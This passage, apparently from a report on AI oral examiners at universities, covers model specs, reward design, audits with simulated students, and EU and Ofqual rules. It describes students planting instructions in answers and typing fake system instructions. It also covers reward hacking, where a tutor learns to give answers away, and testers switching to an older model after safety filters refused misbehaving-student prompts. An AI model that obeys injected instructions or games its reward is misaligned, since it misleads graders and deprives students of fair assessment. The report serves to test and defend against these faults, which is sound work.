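The ranking protects only the rules that a university has written down. If the prompt doesn't mention encouragement and a student asks for more of it, the model should give it. OpenAI also has some defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so telling the model that it is conducting an exam may not be enough. An explicit instruction such as "Do not say whether an answer is right, even if the student asks" is safer.

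Whether the model follows instructions in a student's answer also depends on how the software passes the answer on. Under the *Model Spec*, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions hidden in an essay that the software marks as quoted material. But an answer typed into an ordinary chat arrives as a user message, which does have authority. The model could then treat "Ask me easier questions from now on" as a legitimate request, unless the exam rules forbid it. Passing exam answers to the model as quoted text would prevent this.

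OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adjusts some defaults and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. An examiner that relies on unwritten defaults for its manner could therefore behave differently after an update.

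The NYU and Bar-Ilan systems also used Claude, which is developed by Anthropic. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Claude has to consider three parties: Anthropic, the *operators* who build applications, and the users. In an exam, the operator is the university or its supplier, and the student is the user. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. That emphasis is a reason to explain exam rules as well as state them. For example, refusing to tell a worried student how they are doing looks unkind without the explanation that every student gets the same reply and that reassurance could reveal the answer.

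These documents describe how developers intend models to behave, but models do not always comply. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully reflect it.

### How to train an examiner

Training changes the model itself, so that good conduct depends less on the prompt. It could proceed in three stages.

The developer would begin by having experienced examiners write or edit example dialogues in which the examiner follows every rule. Training on these makes the model more likely to produce the examiner's words in similar situations. The examples should include students who plead, go silent or object, because a model trained only on smooth exams has no example to follow when an exam goes wrong. The model will also learn any mistakes in the examples, such as the examiner saying "Good" only after right answers.

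The next stage uses *preference pairs*, in which people choose the better of two replies at the same point in a conversation. Suppose the student asks, "Is that right?" The reply "I can't comment during the exam. Would you like to add anything?" should beat "Nearly! You've forgotten that the call can fail." A common method trains a second model to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices:

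P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

This is the same curve as in the Rasch model, except that it uses the gap between two replies' scores instead of the gap between a student's ability and a question's difficulty. If reply A scores two units higher than reply B, people should choose A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the examiner to produce replies with high scores. The two replies in a pair should differ in only one important way. If the better one is always shorter, the model may just learn to be brief.

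An exam can go badly even if each reply looks reasonable, so the last stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, scores whole conversations. The model conducts many exams, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Thousands of exams would be too many for real students, so simulated students take them. The designers decide what each simulated student knows.

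Because the designers know the truth, they can reward the examiner for what an exam reveals. Suppose a grader starts with no idea whether a student knows that the call can fail, so each possibility has a probability of 0.5. After reading the transcript, it gives the true possibility a probability of *p*. The information gained, in bits, is

G = log₂(p / 0.5)

If the student knew the point and the grader is now 90% sure of that, the gain is 0.85 bits. If the grader is instead 90% sure that the student did not know it, then *p* is 0.1 and the gain is −2.32 bits. A confident mistake therefore loses many more bits than an equally confident correct judgement gains.

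Leaks need a separate penalty. If the examiner gives a point away and the student agrees, the grader may conclude that the student knew it. For students who really did know it, that conclusion is right, so the formula would reward the leak. Subtracting a penalty for each leak gives

reward = G − λ × number of leaks

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

### Tutors trained not to give answers away

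NYU, Illinois and Bar-Ilan all gave instructions to general-purpose models, and none trained a model to be an examiner. The closest evidence on this kind of training comes from tutoring.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a tutor. After each dialogue, a simulated student attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is the *solve rate*. Several other models judge the teaching, including whether the tutor simply solved the problem. In simplified form,

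reward = solve rate + λ × teaching score

The weight on the teaching score, λ, determines whether training favours a tutor that gives the answer away. Suppose a tutor that reveals the solution gets a solve rate of 1.0 and a teaching score of 0, while one that guides the student gets 0.6 and 1. Revealing the answer then earns a reward of 1.0, and guiding earns 0.6 + λ, so training favours revealing the answer if λ is below 0.4. If λ is very high, whether the student solves the problem has little effect on the reward. Using several judges makes the tutor less likely to learn to exploit the errors of any one of them.

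*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) replaces this trade-off with pass-or-fail conditions. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and it fails if it confirms a student's mistake. It must also not hand over the solution, even "by reducing the remaining work to a triviality". A tutor that meets both conditions earns a reward based on how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

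A student who rises from 40% to 70% has made half the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. The model that checks the conditions reads only what the student could see, so the tutor can work out the solution privately without failing them.

An examiner needs the same kind of condition, because no amount of information should make up for a leaked answer. The correctness condition would need an exception for challenges, in which the examiner presents a wrong argument for the student to rebut.

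The main reward does not transfer, because a tutor is rewarded when the student knows more at the end, and an examiner's job is to give the grader an accurate picture of what the student knew at the start. A student who gets every question wrong and learns nothing earns a tutor no reward, but may have given an examiner all the evidence it needs. A model trained only as a tutor would probably be too ready to guide students towards the answer. The results are therefore a reason to try training examiners in a similar way, but they do not show that it would work.

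### How a reward can go wrong

A reward for information could make the examiner harsh. Suppose 80% of the simulated students do not know a certain point. If the gain is measured from a 50% chance, a grader that always gives an 80% chance that the student doesn't know the point would earn an average of 0.28 bits, even if the examiner never asked about it. Training would then give the examiner less reason to offer a hesitant student a second chance. The designers can fix this by measuring the gain from the true proportion of 80%, so that the assumption alone earns nothing.

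The examiner could also learn to probe endlessly, because another question can usually add a little information. Suppose three successive follow-ups would add 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04 bits. Without a penalty for asking, the examiner would ask all three, but a penalty of 0.10 bits per question would make it stop after two. Code should still limit the number of questions, in case the model misjudges what another one would reveal. Challen and Zilles had their evaluator move on when more prompting seemed unlikely to improve the student's score, which also left time for other topics.

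An examiner trained too heavily against leaking answers might stop asking follow-ups, because the easiest way never to leak one is to read out the approved question and say nothing else. Designers should check that it still asks follow-ups when a student's answer is ambiguous.

Safety should not be a term in the reward. If ignoring a student's panic carried only a small penalty, a sufficiently informative answer could outweigh it. The distress procedure should override the reward, and code should carry it out.

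### How human examiners learn

Human examiners often learn in similar ways. They may watch experienced colleagues, discuss which of two follow-up questions was fairer, or run mock vivas and get feedback. They can calibrate their marking by scoring the same recordings separately and then talking through the differences.

Training human examiners does not eliminate disagreement over marks, according to reviews of grading research that Challen and Zilles cite. They also cite a 1930 study in which teachers disagreed with their own earlier marks, and they describe recalibrating human examiners as "between expensive and impossible". Some large computing courses also simplify the job by giving teams of trained teaching assistants rubrics that allow only a pass or a fail. Others have the examiner read from a detailed script, which resembles moving a rule from the prompt into code.

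A person can often apply a new rule after one explanation, while a model may need many examples. But a university has to train each human examiner separately, and their habits may diverge afterwards, whereas a single correction to an AI examiner, or a single mistake in it, affects every exam. Any change to the AI examiner's model or prompt can also alter its standards, so staff have to test it again.

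## Auditing the examiner before and after use

An *audit* checks whether an AI examiner follows the course's rules and whether its grades can be trusted. It should begin before the first student takes the exam and continue as long as the course uses the software.

### Simulated students

Before the Illinois exam went live, Challen and Zilles tried it on 11 simulated students, each a language model instructed what to know and how to behave. The simulated students ran on an older model, GPT-4o, because the safety filters on the model that ran the exam rejected some of the instructions for misbehaving students.

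Five of the simulated students were honest. Four of them each knew enough to earn a different one of the four grades. The fifth knew everything but began with a superficial answer and added detail when the interviewer asked for more. The other six knew nothing and tested whether bad behaviour could earn a grade. They demanded the answers, made things up, replied in a word or two, changed the subject, typed fake system instructions or applied psychological pressure.

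Ordinary code checked every turn of these conversations for problems such as the interviewer leaking reference material or giving in to a request for the answer, or the evaluator marking a criterion as met without enough evidence. The exam passed all 619 checks, and all 11 simulated students received the intended grade.

### Why the topic had to be invented

A model told to play a student who has never heard of the Turing test still has information about the test, and some of it may appear in its answers. If this "ignorant" student gets a decent grade, the testers can't tell whether the examiner was too generous or the answer was good. A simulated student told to make things up may also say something true by accident.

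Challen and Zilles therefore invented the "Korvath Procedure", a method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself. They made up its inventor, a 2011 paper, its components and its pass condition. Each simulated student's instructions contained only the facts that student was supposed to know. The test ran on the real exam system with the same rubric structure and grading scale.

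The drawback is that the interviewer doesn't know the topic either, so the test can't show whether it would give away things it learned in training. A course should add a second test on its real topics, using answers that people have written in advance. Staff can then make sure that the answers written for an ignorant student contain nothing correct. Prewritten answers can't respond to an unexpected question, so this test works best for checking the examiner's first follow-up.

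### What the 619 checks missed

All 619 checks passed, but they came from conversations with only 11 simulated students, and checks on the same conversation tend to pass or fail together. If each student is counted once, the result is statistically compatible with faults in up to about 24% of conversations, rather than the failure rate below about 0.5% that 619 independent checks would suggest. Challen and Zilles had also revised the system until it passed, so the result mainly shows that they had fixed the faults they already knew about.

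After the semester, their re-marking of real exams found that the live grades were too generous to students who had needed detailed prompting. Sorting the simulated students by what they knew and how readily they said it shows why the tests had missed this:

| | Volunteers detail | Adds detail when asked for more | Answers only what is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | Good student | Student who starts superficially | **Nobody** |
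| Knows nothing | Student who makes things up | Nobody | Student who replies in a word or two |

The only student who said very little also knew nothing, so Challen and Zilles added a "prompted knower", who knows everything but volunteers nothing and gives one fact per question. Under the rubric, this student should get at most the second-highest grade, "satisfactory". The system gave it the top grade and marked every criterion as met, because of the leak described earlier, in which the evaluator put terms from the reference answer into its guidance to the interviewer. The test reproduced the fault found in the real exams and revealed a cause.

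When a model graded the finished transcript instead, the student who knew everything but had been prompted got "needs improvement", one level below "satisfactory". That removes the undeserved top grade but may be too harsh. Once the interviewer has given the answer away, no grader can tell what the student would have said unaided, so the questioning needs fixing as well as the grading.

Other courses can find such gaps earlier by listing the traits that affect a grade, such as knowledge, talkativeness and confidence, and testing simulated students with different combinations of them. Someone outside the development team should also keep a few simulated students secret so that the developers can't adjust the system to fit them.

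### How closely simulated students resemble real ones

Challen and Zilles describe their simulated students as archetypes that do not cover the full range of real students, and they did not measure how closely the two resemble each other. The exam graded every simulated student as intended, but its grades for real students matched a later reading only about a third of the time. Passing the simulated tests therefore did not show that the exam would grade real students accurately.

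Typed simulations would also have missed several of the faults described earlier, such as the hostile sound of NYU's cloned voice and the anxiety that the examiner's silence limit caused students. To find such faults, courses need human volunteers, including some with disabilities and some working in a second language. Simulated students are more useful for testing rare events. No student at Bar-Ilan triggered the distress procedure, so only tests could show whether it worked.

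A course can compare simulated and real transcripts, for example by the length of the answers or how often students say "I don't know". But it matters more whether simulated students expose the faults that real students would. To find out, staff can put a known fault, such as the Illinois rule that ended conversations too early, back into a test copy of the examiner. If the simulated students don't reveal it, they probably won't reveal similar faults that nobody knows about.

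### Matched tests

In a *matched test*, staff give the system the same answers more than once, changing only one detail, such as the student's name, accent or dialect. If the score consistently changes with that detail, the content of the answers can't be the reason.

Changing a name is easy. Speakers of a dialect should reword the answers in that dialect, and a subject expert should confirm that both versions make the same points. Several people with different accents can read the same script aloud, which tests the speech recognition and the grading together.

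Some of the difference between two scores will be due to chance. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, Ofqual researcher Joanna Williamson (2026) notes that generative AI may not give the same answer the same mark every time. Staff should therefore also grade the unchanged version repeatedly to see how much its score varies.

Because each transcript is compared with itself, a matched test needs far fewer transcripts than a comparison of two groups of students. If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, the number of pairs needed to estimate the average difference to within ±*w* marks, with 95% confidence, is

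n = (1.96 × s / w)²

If the differences in marks between the two versions of each transcript have a standard deviation of 4 marks out of 100, staff need about 62 transcripts to estimate the average difference to within one mark. For the same precision, comparing two separate groups whose marks have a standard deviation of 10 would take about 768 students in each group. A matched test also needs no human marks. Grading both versions of 62 transcripts five times each would cost about $600 at NYU's spring 2026 price of $0.96 per exam.

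Staff should look at individual pairs as well as the average, because a new name could raise some marks and lower others, and either change could affect whether a student passes.

Staff can test the questioning by replaying the same conversation up to a half-right answer, changing the student's dialect, and comparing how often the examiner probes, hints or moves on in its next message. Later questions are not comparable because the conversations will have diverged.

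A matched test detects only the effect of what the staff changed. If a grader rewards long answers and one group tends to write shorter ones, changing the names won't reveal this bias. Matched tests therefore can't replace comparisons between real groups. None of the published accounts of AI vivas at universities describes a matched test.

### What to record during live exams

The software should keep running totals for the whole course, because some faults, such as the NYU examiner's bias towards one case, can't be seen in a single transcript.

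| Measure | What to count | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leading questions and leaks | Examiner messages that reveal a point that earns marks | Automatic detection misses paraphrases |
| Hints | Hints per question, compared across answers of similar quality | Weaker students need more hints |
| Interruptions | Times the examiner speaks before the student has finished | The software may mistake a thinking pause for the end of an answer |
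| Referrals to staff | Distress, objections, suspected cheating and technical faults, each counted separately | Zero may mean that the alert is broken |
| Backup models | Questions asked or answers graded by a substitute model | A rare substitute can still affect a student's whole exam |

Staff should look at the worst exams as well as the average, and check a sample of messages by hand to see how many leading questions the automatic count misses. To test the alerts, a staff member can occasionally take a practice exam, type "I can't go on", and see whether anyone gets in touch.

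The last row matters because AI services sometimes fail to respond. Bar-Ilan's system normally ran on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Sarne and colleagues, the system switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 if Opus returned no answer, and to a Gemini model as a last resort. Switching is better than letting an exam crash, but a substitute may question or grade differently, so it has to pass the same tests as the main model.

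### Random checks as well as flagged exams

Staff should read every exam that the system flags. The random sample of other exams recommended earlier helps staff catch mistakes that the grading models share, and it also lets them estimate the total number of wrong grades.

Suppose a course has 1,000 exams and the software flags 30. Staff re-mark all 30 and find 12 wrong grades. They also re-mark 100 of the other 970, chosen at random, and find 4. The estimated total is

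12 + (4 / 100) × 970 ≈ 51 wrong grades

Reading only the flagged exams would have found 12 wrong grades and missed about 39. Pooling the two sets would also give a misleading error rate of 12% (16 wrong grades out of 130), when the estimate for the whole course is about 5%. That estimate is still rough because the random sample contained only 4 wrong grades, so the true total could be anywhere from about 23 to 108.

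A system that flags exams by its own confidence can also miss errors. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marking agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The software referred responses to people when its confidence was low. But, as Williamson points out, a model's confidence doesn't necessarily reflect its accuracy, so the software could be confident in some wrong marks, and nobody would review them.

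Random checks should start in the first week. At Illinois, the instructor reviewed no transcripts during the semester, partly because the course was new and nobody had asked for a regrade. The later re-marking lowered at least 18 of the 40 live grades from the top level. A random sample of five would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of those 18, though a reader would still have had to notice the problem.

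### Retesting after a change

Even a narrow change to the examiner can affect grades. When Challen and Zilles changed the rule for ending a conversation, the weaker simulated students started getting the wrong grades. This showed up in testing, before real students used the new version.

A new model can change the grading too. Between NYU's two cohorts, Ipeirotis and Rizakos upgraded only one of their three grading models, Gemini. Its first-round grades went from 3.3 points above Claude's to 2.0 above. The new version may have been stricter, or the clearer questions in the second cohort may have reduced disagreement. Regrading the first cohort's transcripts with the new version would help separate these explanations.

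Courses should fix the exact model version where the supplier allows it, and rerun the simulated students, matched tests and stored transcripts before changing the model, prompt, rubric or settings. They should repeat each test many times, because a fault may appear only occasionally. A single run has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects 10% of conversations, while 29 runs have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Running 12 simulated students 29 times each would cost about $94 at the Illinois median of $0.27 per conversation, plus the cost of simulating the students.

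### Incidents and suspension

An incident record should state what happened, which versions were running, who was affected, how staff found out and what they changed. Staff should record small failures too. In one attempt at Illinois, for example, the final grading step failed, and the student got an apology but no grade. That did little harm in a practice exam, but the same failure in a final exam would need a same-day response. Each incident should also lead to a new test, as the generous grades at Illinois led to the prompted knower.

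The university should decide before the first exam what would make it suspend the examiner. Some failures justify stopping all exams immediately, such as ignoring a student in distress, showing a student someone else's work, or revealing answers to several students.

Grading errors need a numerical limit, because every grader makes some. Suppose the university tolerates serious errors in up to 5% of grades, and staff re-mark a random sample of 50. They could stop releasing grades if they find six or more serious errors. They would find that many only about 4% of the time if the true error rate were exactly 5%, but about 78% of the time if it were 15%. A larger sample would make them more likely to detect a 15% error rate.

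If only the AI examiner's grading is faulty, staff can suspend the grading and let the AI keep questioning students while people mark the transcripts. If the questioning is faulty, human examiners have to take over or the exams have to wait. The suspended software should return only after it passes the test it failed, and staff should recheck the grades it gave before the suspension.

### Who should audit, and what to publish

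People who helped build the systems wrote or co-wrote the accounts of all five deployments. At Illinois, the two authors also did the human re-marking. The one who had built the system was the stricter grader, so developers don't always favour their own work, but students can't know that in advance.

The course team can run the automatic tests. Someone outside it, such as an assessment office or another department, should choose the random sample, hold the secret set of simulated students and have the power to suspend the exam. British universities already appoint external examiners from other institutions, who could re-mark some of the sample. Auditors also need to keep marking student work themselves on a regular basis. Williamson warns that relying on AI could reduce expertise in assessment, which would leave fewer people able to recognise a bad grade.

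The university should publish the model versions, the test results (including failed tests), the estimated error rate with its margin of error, and the numbers of referrals, appeals and incidents. Sarne and colleagues set five success criteria before extracting their data and promised to report any that were not met. Ipeirotis and Rizakos have published their anonymised data and analysis scripts so others can check their figures. The university should withhold future topics, the secret simulated students, and any results for groups so small that readers could identify someone.

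### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which almost certainly covers an AI examiner that grades students. According to the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act*, the category also includes systems that monitor prohibited behaviour during tests, but may exclude administrative uses. An AI examiner used only for ungraded practice may also qualify, because the Act includes evaluations used to steer a student's learning.

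These rules still apply when a lecturer approves the grades. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is one of the rules' requirements and does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

After the July 2026 amendments, the main obligations apply to education from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include the duties of suppliers and users.

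Under those sections, the supplier has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure appropriate accuracy. The university has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, tell students it is in use, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A university that builds its own examiner has both sets of duties. The Act also covers suppliers outside the EU that place a system on the EU market, so an American company selling an AI examiner to a French university would have to comply.

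### AI as the only marker

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, is stricter. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), it confirms that using AI alone to award marks does not comply with its rules, and says AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It does see promise, though, in using AI to check human marking and train new markers.

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that AI could not be the sole marker. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make marks unfair. It also considers that using AI as the only remote invigilator is unlikely to comply with its rules. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, notes in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", and that the rule also applies when a school or college does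 the marking. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but kept the same regulatory approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

It is less clear how much human marking would be enough. Williamson discusses having people second-mark all or only some responses, or having experts monitor the statistics, and calls how much human involvement is needed a key open question. Bar-Ilan's system, which recorded grades before anyone had reviewed them, would clearly fail Ofqual's rule. NYU's rule for flagging exams would probably fail too, because it sent only about 3% of exams in the second cohort to a person. The ban concerns marking, so it would not by itself stop an AI from asking the questions if a person marked the answers.

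Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications, not university degrees, so a university could let an AI grade a viva without breaking Ofqual's rule. But it might still have to show the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, that the grades are reliable. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that the Office for Students can impose registration conditions or fines if assessments do not meet its requirements. The advice in that article is about students' use of AI, not AI marking.
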